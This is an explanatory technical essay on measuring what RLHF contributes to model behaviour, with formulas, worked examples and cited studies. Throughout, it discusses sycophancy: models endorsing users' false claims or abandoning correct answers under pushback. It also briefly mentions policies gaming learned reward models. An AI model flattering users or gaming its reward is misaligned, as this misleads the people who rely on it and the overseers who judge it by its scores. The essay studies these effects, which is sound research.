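# Measuring what RLHF does to a language model's behaviour

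## Training stages and what counts as an effect of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers first fit a separate reward model to those judgements, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both in 2022, and many leading assistants since then have been trained with some version of it.

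RLHF follows a very long stage in which a model learns to predict text and at least one stage in which it learns to imitate good answers. Recent models also go through several other kinds of training. If the finished assistant tells users what they want to hear, any of these stages could be responsible. Finding out which one requires knowing what each stage trains for and what would count as an effect of RLHF.

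### Predicting text and imitating answers

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in view of the tokens before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters θ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where D is an enormous collection of texts and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. The quantity falls when the model gives more probability to the token that really came next. Neither truth nor the wishes of a user appear anywhere in the formula. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch: training captures the statistics of language, while users have goals of their own.

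Pretraining produces the base model. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (2026), illustrates how a base model behaves with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base answers George W. Bush, then continues into executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that has been through the full set of later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

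Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false, and asks for more detail. A base model will continue as if the claim were true about as often as similar passages in its training text do.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss and changes the data. Developers collect prompts x with example responses y and minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

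In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), only the response tokens count toward the loss, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. SFT trains the model to imitate the example responses. It doesn't compare better and worse responses, or use responses the model generates itself. If the examples correct users who are wrong about the Great Wall, the model will tend to do the same, but it will tend to agree with those users if the examples do.

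### Learning from comparisons

For RLHF, a rater reads a prompt with two responses and picks one. Developers turn many such choices into a score by assuming the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, in which the chance that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

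Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The reward model r is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and developers train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. This loss falls as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's, whatever the raters' reason for choosing it. If raters pick the response that agrees with the false Great Wall claim 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in that response's favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this transfer of bias from raters to the reward.

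Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, writes its own responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

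The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by β. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. A response whose probability has doubled relative to the reference model contributes ln 2, about 0.69. The objective therefore rewards high scores and penalises responses that are improbable under the reference model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. (Shapira and colleagues write the penalty with 1/β, so in their formulas a larger β lets the policy move further away.) The objective has an exact mathematical solution, which lets researchers predict some changes in behaviour without training a model.

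Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but needs neither a reward model nor any sampling from the policy. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big],\qquad \rho_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with each measured against its probability under the reference model. The preferred response can therefore become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. DPO learns from a fixed dataset of response pairs, which may have come from other models, whereas in RLHF the reward model scores responses written by the current policy.

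Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces preferences with a program that checks the outcome, for instance whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. The result of the check is the reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compares idealised versions of this training and SFT. It defines an SFT run as a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) whose cross-entropy against a target distribution never rises, and a run with verifiable rewards as a series whose expected reward never falls. A maths checker doesn't score answers about the Great Wall, so if this training changes how often the model goes along with the claim about it, the change is a side effect.

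### What people mean by RLHF

According to Lambert's RLHF Book, interest in post-training (all the training after pretraining) was largely interest in RLHF in early 2023, and people came to use the name for several overlapping methods. The book treats RLHF as one part of preference fine-tuning, a wider family that includes DPO and is itself one part of post-training. The feedback is also not always human. Many current preference datasets contain pairs that a language model judged, or pairs in which one response counts as better simply because a stronger model wrote it.

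A claim about RLHF in the wide sense may rest on a model that never went through reinforcement learning against human preferences. Olmo 3 Instruct is such a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, training on a further 100 billion tokens of selected data, an extension to long documents, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. None of these stages is RLHF in the narrow sense, which means fitting a reward model to comparisons and then running reinforcement learning against it. Researchers often use Olmo to study where behaviours come from because the Allen Institute for AI, which built it, released the data and checkpoints for every stage.

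### A recipe with eight stages

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that trains the public base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base in eight stages, one of which is called RLHF. Each stage starts from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. The recipe gives a fair idea of how much other training surrounds an RLHF stage in 2026.

| Stage | What it is for | Where the training signal comes from |
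|---|---|---|
| SFT | Broad ability, answer format | 9.01 million example responses |
| Reasoning RL | Mathematics, science | Automatic checking |
| Coding RL | Programming problems | Automatic checking |
| Instruction-following RL | Exact constraints, several turns | A language model judging by a rubric |
| General agent | Use of tools | Rule-based checks |
| Coding agent | Work in a software environment | Running tests |
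| Search agent | Finding answers on the web | A language model as judge |
| RLHF | Concise, helpful, harmless answers | A learned reward model |

The training stages are ordered by how easily a policy could game each one's reward. A learned reward model is the easiest to game, so RLHF comes last and is the shortest stage.

This final stage uses human preferences only indirectly. Chang and colleagues took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, but did not train on the comparisons. Instead, they scored every response with an existing open reward model and adjusted the scores with a penalty on long responses. Any measured effect of "the RLHF stage" on Rufus-Air is therefore the combined effect of the reward model, the length penalty and the choice of prompts.

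### An effect is a difference between two models

To speak of an effect, one first needs a number to track. Let g(x, y) be a behaviour statistic, a value assigned to each response. Shapira and colleagues use one that equals 1 when the prompt conveys a false belief and the response endorses it, and 0 otherwise. (A model that makes the same mistake without any hint from the user is merely wrong, and their statistic leaves such cases out.) The effect of a treatment on g is then

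$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_1(\cdot\mid x)}\,g(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,g(x,y)\Big],$$

where $\pi_1$ is the model that received the treatment, $\pi_0$ is the model that would have existed without it, and D is the set of prompts. If the treated model endorses false claims in 30% of cases and the untreated one in 20%, the effect is 10 percentage points on those prompts. Other prompts could give another figure.

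Researchers already use differences of this form under various names. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) define "drift magnitude" as the change between two checkpoints in the probability that a model's responses support, oppose or stay neutral on a topic such as immigration. They average over 50 questions per topic and five sampled responses per question. When they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral response on immigration rose by 0.38 during SFT alone. Someone who compared only the base model with the finished assistant could easily have attributed that shift to later preference training.

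The main difficulty is choosing the baseline $\pi_0$. The last stage of Rufus-Air's training raised its win rate on a creative-writing benchmark, judged by a language model, from 38.6% to 53.0%, a gain of about 14 points over the checkpoint from which the stage began. The official GLM-4.5-Air, which its own developers post-trained from the same base model, scores 60.3%, about 7 points above Rufus-Air. Only the first difference is evidence about the effect of the RLHF stage, because the official model differs from Rufus-Air in its entire post-training.

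When RLHF comes last, the checkpoint just before it is a natural $\pi_0$. When further stages follow, comparing against that checkpoint right after RLHF shows the immediate effect, but not how much of it remains in the final model. Measuring what remains requires a second model that skips RLHF but goes through all the later stages. Few people pay to train one, though it is feasible at small scale. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, put a treated model and a control through SFT, DPO and two rounds of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using the same settings for both.

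### Three questions about one behaviour

The question "Does RLHF make models agree with false claims?" can be about at least three effects: what the RLHF stage adds to the SFT model, what reinforcement learning adds over SFT on the same information, or what the human preferences add, whichever algorithm uses them. Measuring each effect requires comparing a different pair of models, and people often use evidence about one effect to answer a question about another.

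*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures a pair for each in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with DPO in place of RLHF. The test uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly at first. A simulated user then objects in one of eleven ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to experts. The statistic is 1 if the model switches to a wrong answer, thereby agreeing with the false claim that its first answer was mistaken.

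| What one wants to know | Model with the treatment | Model without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the preference stage adds to the SFT model | After DPO: 32% | SFT checkpoint: 12% | 20 points |
| What the algorithm adds over SFT on the same information | After DPO: 32% | SFT checkpoint after more SFT, on the preferred responses: under 22% | More than 10 points |
| What the preferences add | DPO, original labels: 35% | DPO, labels reversed: 0.6% | About 34 points |

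(The 22% bound follows from the finding that extra SFT produced less than half of DPO's increase. The first figure in the last row is 35% rather than 32% because that row uses only part of the preference data.) These differences overlap and do not add up to a total.

A developer deciding whether to run the DPO stage would want to know about the 20-point change in the top row. The comparison doesn't show whether the data, the objective or the amount of training caused the change, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints differ in all three. The result also doesn't transfer to other recipes. In the official Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, the same behaviour falls slightly between SFT and DPO.

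To isolate the effect of the algorithm, both models have to start from the same checkpoint and learn from the same information. The second condition is hard to meet. Blank and colleagues gave the SFT run the preferred responses, but SFT cannot use the rejected ones, so DPO had more to learn from. Their result supports the idea that the contrast between good and bad responses matters a good deal for this behaviour. Six other objectives built on such a contrast raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. None of this isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, which DPO does not use. For RLHF, a fairer comparison would be with a model trained by SFT on the responses that the same reward model ranks highest among many samples. Both models would then learn from the reward model's judgements, and the remaining difference would be in how training uses them.

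To test the effect of the preferences, one keeps the algorithm and the prompts fixed and changes which response counts as better. The rate was 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the reversed labels. This is strong evidence that the direction of the labels drives the behaviour, because both runs used the same responses with the roles exchanged. The gap combines the effects of two opposite sets of preferences, so measuring either effect alone requires a baseline. The SFT model's rate was 12%, so the original labels raised it by about 23 points and the reversed labels lowered it by about 11. Randomly assigned labels would be another reasonable baseline, and there is no reason to expect them to give the same 12%.

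The labels in that last row also involved no human raters. Every preferred response came from Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model from Alibaba, and every rejected response came from its much smaller relative Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to objections about 22 times as often as the smaller one. The experiment therefore shows that preference data can teach a model this behaviour, but not how much of it human raters' preferences would produce. Measuring that would require training one model on comparisons made by people and a second, in the same way, on labels that don't reflect those people's preference for agreement.

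## Why the effect is hard to separate from fine-tuning and data

In 2022 a researcher published a widely read post about odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, a language model that OpenAI sold access to, and attributed the behaviour to RLHF in the title. The researcher then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. The evidence had looked good, and the cause of the behaviour was still unknown after the correction.

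### The text-davinci-002 episode

The post compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. Davinci's replies varied much more. The post also compared the models' responses to a request for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The fine-tuned model's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to about 70%, depending on the wording.

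Researchers call this narrowing onto a few outputs mode collapse. A common way to measure it is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of output i. A model that gives all 101 integers equal chances has an entropy of ln 101, or about 4.6. If one integer takes 70% and the other hundred share the rest evenly, the entropy drops to about 2.0.

The author tested whether the low entropy arose simply because fine-tuning had sharpened the model's probabilities. Users can sharpen or flatten these with a setting called temperature, so the author raised it to try to undo the effect. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense without first becoming varied and sensible. The author also rewrote sentences in the middle of an answer and let the model continue. In one case it still reached the same final sentence, word for word.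 Fine-tuning had therefore done more than sharpen the probabilities, and training that rewards one kind of answer seemed a natural explanation.

The belief that this training was RLHF goes back to OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Its main text describes RLHF, names the resulting models InstructGPT and presents them as the new default on the company's API. A footnote says the deployed versions were trained on the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different" method. The post's author had discussed text-davinci-002 with dozens of people over several months before finding that footnote, and nobody had questioned that it was trained with RLHF. People still argue about who was at fault. The opening post of *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, a 2025 forum thread, calls the announcement a lie, while a reply says only that the documentation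 was easy to misread.

OpenAI later named the method FeedME and described it as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* also distinguishes text-davinci-002, a product of supervised fine-tuning, from its successor text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with PPO against a reward model.

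This doesn't quite rule out RLHF as the cause, though. Jan Leike of OpenAI told a reader that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some of them had been through RLHF and were already repetitive, text-davinci-002 could have learned the repetition from their outputs.

Once text-davinci-003 was available, other researchers repeated the number prompts on it and found that this RLHF model did not show the strong preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than its fine-tuned descendants, and they concluded that mode collapse was more a feature of the supervised model, text-davinci-002, than of the RLHF one. They also had to correct their baseline. Like the original post, they had used davinci, but text-davinci-002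 and text-davinci-003 descend from code-davinci-002. On one prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, but they called this result weaker than hoped because text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer that prompt with a number at all.

They also offered a theoretical reason. RLHF includes a KL penalty, and a small KL divergence between two distributions limits how far apart their entropies can be. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such penalty. The argument is sound, but the bound may be too loose to matter in practice, as they admitted. And when the SFT model is the reference, the penalty does nothing to restore variety that SFT has already removed.

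OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later provided contrary evidence. After RLHF, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well and had lower entropy on the tasks tested. The researchers responded with a note accepting this as a case of RLHF lowering entropy. They kept two weaker claims, that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than many people believed and that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more collapse than fine-tuning does. Their evidence, four prompts about a single number, could hardly have supported stronger claims. At least one experienced user, who had written a lot of poetry with both models, found text-davinci-003 much narrower than the other.

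More prompts would not have fixed the comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI warned in its documentation that even models trained by the same method might have been trained on different data, because it used the best datasets it had at the time. Any difference between the two models could come from the algorithm, newer data, or both.

### Undisclosed recipes

Researchers could not have found the mistake about text-davinci-002 by studying its outputs, since either kind of training can make a model repetitive. Only OpenAI knew which kind it had used, and developers of closed models still disclose little. The documentation for o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, describes the training data as public internet text, information from partners, and information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". According to Stanford CRFM's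 *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on disclosure, this leaves it unclear exactly how OpenAI acquired the data. The material from human trainers could be demonstrations for SFT, comparisons for RLHF, or something else.

Outsiders rely on indirect clues. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* uses knowledge cutoffs and usage prices to guess which models share a base. Two models with different knowledge cutoffs are unlikely to come from the same base model, and two with similar prices are probably of similar size. These clues can help someone choose a plausible $\pi_0$, but they don't show what the raters preferred or how many rounds of RLHF a model went through.

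Even full disclosure would not always allow a clean comparison of a model before and after RLHF. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the 2022 InstructGPT recipe as a single pipeline from SFT to a reward model to reinforcement learning, and the closed recipes of 2024 as using many stages of RLHF. With several rounds, several checkpoints come just before an RLHF stage, but only the earliest is free of RLHF. In the survey's account of 2026, recipes split into many specialist models, which then serve as teachers for one final model. Some of those teachers may have been through RLHF, so the final model can pick up its effects without having an RLHF stage of its own.

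### Different data at each stage

Even when the recipe is public and has only one RLHF stage, that stage brings in new data along with a new algorithm. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected the comparisons on a larger set of prompts than the demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, it also mixed in a small fraction of GPT-3's original pretraining text and trained on it with the ordinary next-token loss. This limited how much RLHF lowered the model's scores on academic language tasks, and it worked better than raising the KL penalty. Comparing InstructGPT before and after this stage therefore measures the combined effect of the reward, the new prompts and some extra pretraining.

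*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which scores answers from 1 to 5 on 12 separate skills, compared Vicuna-13B with StableVicuna-13B. Vicuna's developers made it by supervised fine-tuning of Meta's LLaMA, and StableVicuna is Vicuna after an RLHF stage. StableVicuna scored higher on logical thinking and lower on most other skills.

StableVicuna's gain in logic and losses in other skills, relative to Vicuna, may be due to its new training data rather than to RLHF itself. Its developers ran RLHF on a mixture of three public instruction datasets and fitted the reward model to a mixture of three preference datasets, none of which had been used to train Vicuna. Ye and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the RLHF data was worse than the SFT data. One test would be to continue training Vicuna with SFT on answers from the same datasets and see whether the same skills decline. If they did,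 the data would be the more likely cause. If they did not, the preference data, the reward model and the algorithm would all remain possible causes.

The same work shows how much data can matter when the algorithm stays fixed. The team compared versions of LLaMA 13B fine-tuned on five different instruction datasets. The version trained on Flan V2, a collection with mostly short responses, did worse than the others on most skills, but about as well on questions whose reference answers had fewer than five words. It had learned to give short answers, and most of the test called for longer ones. The measured effect of RLHF would therefore differ depending on which of the five models served as the SFT baseline.

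In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to stop them refusing harmful requests, then trained the edited models further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed 69% of the edit's effect on average, while RLHF removed 2%. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the training method, because the datasets and settings also differed. About one in a thousand SFT examples contained a written refusal, while the RLHF runs used only prompts and a reward model that scored harmful answers low.

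### Outputs of RLHF models reused for fine-tuning

Vicuna is also flawed as an example of a model without RLHF. Its training data consisted of about 70,000 GPT-3.5 responses that people had obtained through ChatGPT and shared on a website. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so Vicuna learned to imitate a model shaped by a reward model, even though it was never trained with one itself. Alpaca, another popular LLaMA derivative, has the same problem because its 52,000 training examples came from text-davinci-003. Comparing StableVicuna with Vicuna therefore measures the effect of further RLHF on a model that RLHF had already influenced indirectly.

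A model trained on another model's outputs seems to pick up its manner more than its knowledge. Ye and colleagues found that Vicuna and a similar model, WizardLM, nearly matched GPT-3.5 on readability, conciseness and acknowledging their own limits, but fell well behind it on logic and factual accuracy. The scores came from GPT-4, which tends to rate the style of GPT-3.5 highly, so they may overstate how good the imitation was. However, human raters who scored Vicuna on a sample of 200 questions found the same large gap in logic and background knowledge. Tone, length and hedging are also the traits that people most readily credit to RLHF, so this copying makes it harder to tell how much RLHF itself contributed to them.

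Two models trained with SFT can behave differently because different teacher models wrote their training responses. A version of Alpaca trained on GPT-4's responses outscored the original on every skill that Ye and colleagues measured. SFT can also transfer a teacher's values as well as its style. Training on WildChat conversations, which users had with ChatGPT, moved a Llama 3 model towards neutral answers on immigration.

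A developer can accurately measure what an RLHF stage adds to a model like Vicuna by comparing the checkpoints before and after it. But if the SFT baseline has already learned to flatter users from an RLHF-trained teacher, the same comparison will underestimate how much RLHF as an industry practice makes assistants flatter their users.

### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Going back to the base model doesn't fully solve the problem. Developers draw much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a growing share of those pages comes from chatbots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages in the archive's August 2026 snapshot contained text that an AI had written or edited, based on about 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots going back to January 2019. The share grew by 4.6 percentage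 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Programs that detect AI text miss some of it and also flag some human text, so the researchers corrected the count of flagged pages for each detector's error rates. They estimated the rate of missed cases from texts of known origin, and the rate of false alarms partly from old snapshots, which should contain almost no AI text. They also let the error rates vary with the language and type of site. Even before chatbots became popular, the uncorrected estimate of the share of AI text was well above the corrected one.

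Chatbot text is spread unevenly across the web. Its share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest links from other important sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6% on the few hundred best-connected sites. It was more common on English pages than on pages in other languages, and less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones. A developer's choice of sites therefore affects how much chatbot text a base model is trained on. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), an earlier study, counted only sites whose pages are mostly AI-written. These made up 4.3% of some 10,500 randomly chosen sites, and 10.1% of those that Common Crawl had first visited in 2024 or 2025.

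Developers filter web pages heavily before training on them, so the share of AI text on the web can differ from its share in training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examines two widely used filtered pretraining corpora, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. In both, a detector's estimate of the probability of AI text stayed flat until ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, then rose sharply. The analysis left out the part of Nemotron-CC that its makers had deliberately generated with models, so the rise there comes from ordinary web text. Four telltale expressions followed the same pattern, including "delve", "it's important to note" and "as a large language model". Assistants often begin a refusal or a disclaimer with the last of these. Filtering therefore doesn't remove all such text, and a base model that learns to predict it begins to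 learn how an assistant refuses.

None of these measurements establishes how much chatbot text changes a base model's behaviour. Comparing a model trained on older text with one trained on newer text would not isolate the effect, because Thomas and colleagues found that the length, topics and vocabulary of web text had been drifting since 2013, long before chatbots could have contributed. A better experiment would remove suspected AI text from a recent corpus and retrain, though the detector's errors would affect which text was removed. For now, the cleanest base models are those trained on corpora that end before ChatGPT, such as DCLM-Baseline, whose text runs from 2013 to 2022.

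Developers also deliberately change what goes into a base model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* notes that base models are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected text. A base model from 2026 can still serve as $\pi_0$ for measuring what its own post-training added, but it is a poor guide to how models would behave if nobody had ever used RLHF. A fair comparison also depends on the prompt, because a base model may show an assistant's habits only when the prompt looks like a conversation.

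### Effects that depend on order

Imagine that all these obstacles are gone. The recipe is public, the data contains no chatbot text, and the developers have trained every combination of stages. They then measure how often each model refuses a fixed set of requests. The rates here are invented:

| | Without RLHF | With RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 5% | 40% |
| With SFT | 60% | 70% |

RLHF raises the refusal rate by 35 points when applied to the base model, but by only 10 when applied to the SFT model. Both figures are correct, and they differ because SFT has already taught the model to refuse most of the requests that RLHF would have taught it to refuse. SFT alone raises the base model's rate by 55 points, so the two stages together raise it by 65, less than the 90 points you get by adding their separate effects.

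One way to get a single number for each stage is to average its contribution over the two possible orders. RLHF adds 35 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so it averages 22.5. SFT adds 55 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it averages 42.5. The two averages sum to the combined gain of 65 points. This method is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

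The average is still a convention. The 25 points by which 90 exceeds 65 come from combining the stages, and no measurement can show which stage accounts for them. Averaging takes half of them off each stage, on the principle that both orders deserve equal weight. Someone could reasonably object that only the order the developers used should count, and since they ran SFT first, SFT should get 55 points and RLHF 10.

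RLHF's share of the change also depends on the scale used. Percentages have little room to move near 0 and 100, so statisticians often use log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), instead. For the same four models, averaging over both orders gives RLHF about 35% of the total change in percentage points and about 39% in log-odds.

The table also assumes that a model trained with both stages is the same whichever came first, which does not hold in real training. Suppose RLHF followed by SFT ends at 62% rather than 70% because SFT overwrites some of what RLHF taught. The average for RLHF is still 22.5 points, but the average for SFT falls to 38.5. They sum to 61 points, while the actual change was 65 points in one order and 57 in the other, so the two averages no longer divide up the change from either order.

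The 35 points and the 10 points come from somewhat different RLHF procedures, because without an SFT model the developers need another starting point for the reward model and another reference for the KL penalty. Four models were also enough only because there were two stages. Averaging over every order for a recipe with eight stages, like the one for Rufus-Air, would take 256 models if the order made no difference to the result, and far more if it did.

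Most decisions don't require the average change of 22.5 points. A developer considering dropping RLHF from the finished recipe should expect the refusal rate to fall by 10 points, from 70% to 60%. A developer who has only a base model and is considering RLHF alone should expect it to rise by 35 points.

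## Predicting the effect from the reward and the starting model

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective depends only on the reference model, the reward and β. A developer who has all three can calculate, before training, how often the trained model would endorse a false claim, refuse a request, or show any other behaviour that a statistic g measures. Real training only approximates the solution, so the developer also needs to know where the calculation is inaccurate.

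### The ideal solution

Take a single prompt x and suppose that training could give each response to it any probability whatever. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best choice in a few lines. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one average. Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the problem into minimising

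$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the average above leaves

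$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\log Z(x).$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

To get from the reference model to π*, one multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. For any two responses to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

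Ideal RLHF thus reweights responses that the reference model already gives. If a response had zero probability under the reference model, no reward could make it appear. Language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so a rare response can become common, but only if its advantage in reward is large compared with β.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

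When β is small, RLHF can turn a weak preference among raters into nearly uniform behaviour in the model. Raters prefer agreement with the Great Wall claim 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, so RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. A model that starts at 40% agreement goes to 50% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments, the odds grow almost 58-fold and agreement reaches 97.5%.

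### Recovering the reward from two models

Taking the logarithm of the solution and rearranging it gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log-ratio of the two models recovers the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose agreement rises from 40% to 64.4% at β = 1. The log-ratio is ln(0.644/0.4), or about 0.48, for agreeing and ln(0.356/0.6), or about −0.52, for correcting. The difference is 1, so agreeing must have scored 1 point more than correcting.

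The constant can't be recovered. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the choices the Bradley-Terry model predicts or the best policy. We can therefore use log-ratios to rank answers to the same question, but not to tell whether answers to one question scored higher than answers to another. The same property makes DPO possible, because Z(x) cancels when we substitute the log-ratios for the rewards in the Bradley-Terry model, leaving the DPO loss.

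Researchers can compute a log-ratio for any pair of models, including an SFT model and its base model, where nobody fitted a reward. Any trained model is the ideal solution for some reward, which is β times its own log-ratio. The calculation is evidence about the reward a developer used only if the training was RLHF and came close to its ideal solution. Otherwise it describes how the two models differ, which is how researchers who compare checkpoints use it, often token by token.

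### From the reward to the behaviour

Shapira and colleagues turn the ideal solution into a formula for the change in any bounded behaviour statistic. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, and their "base" policy is the reference model.) The average of g under π* is the reference model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by Z(x). Since Z(x) is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, subtracting the original average of g gives

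$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The behaviour becomes more common on a prompt if the responses that show it tend to have larger weights $e^{r/\beta}$. Estimating the right-hand side requires only responses from the reference model and their scores.

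For a statistic that is always 0 or 1, let p be the share of the reference model's responses with g = 1. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among those responses and $m_0$ the average among the rest. The change is then

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}.$$

Suppose the starting model agrees 40% of the time, every agreeing response has a reward of 1, every correcting response has a reward of 0, and β = 1. Then Z is 0.4e + 0.6, or about 1.69, and the new agreement rate is 0.4e/Z, or 64.4%.

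| Agreement in the starting model | After ideal RLHF, β = 1 | After best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64.4% | 87.0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

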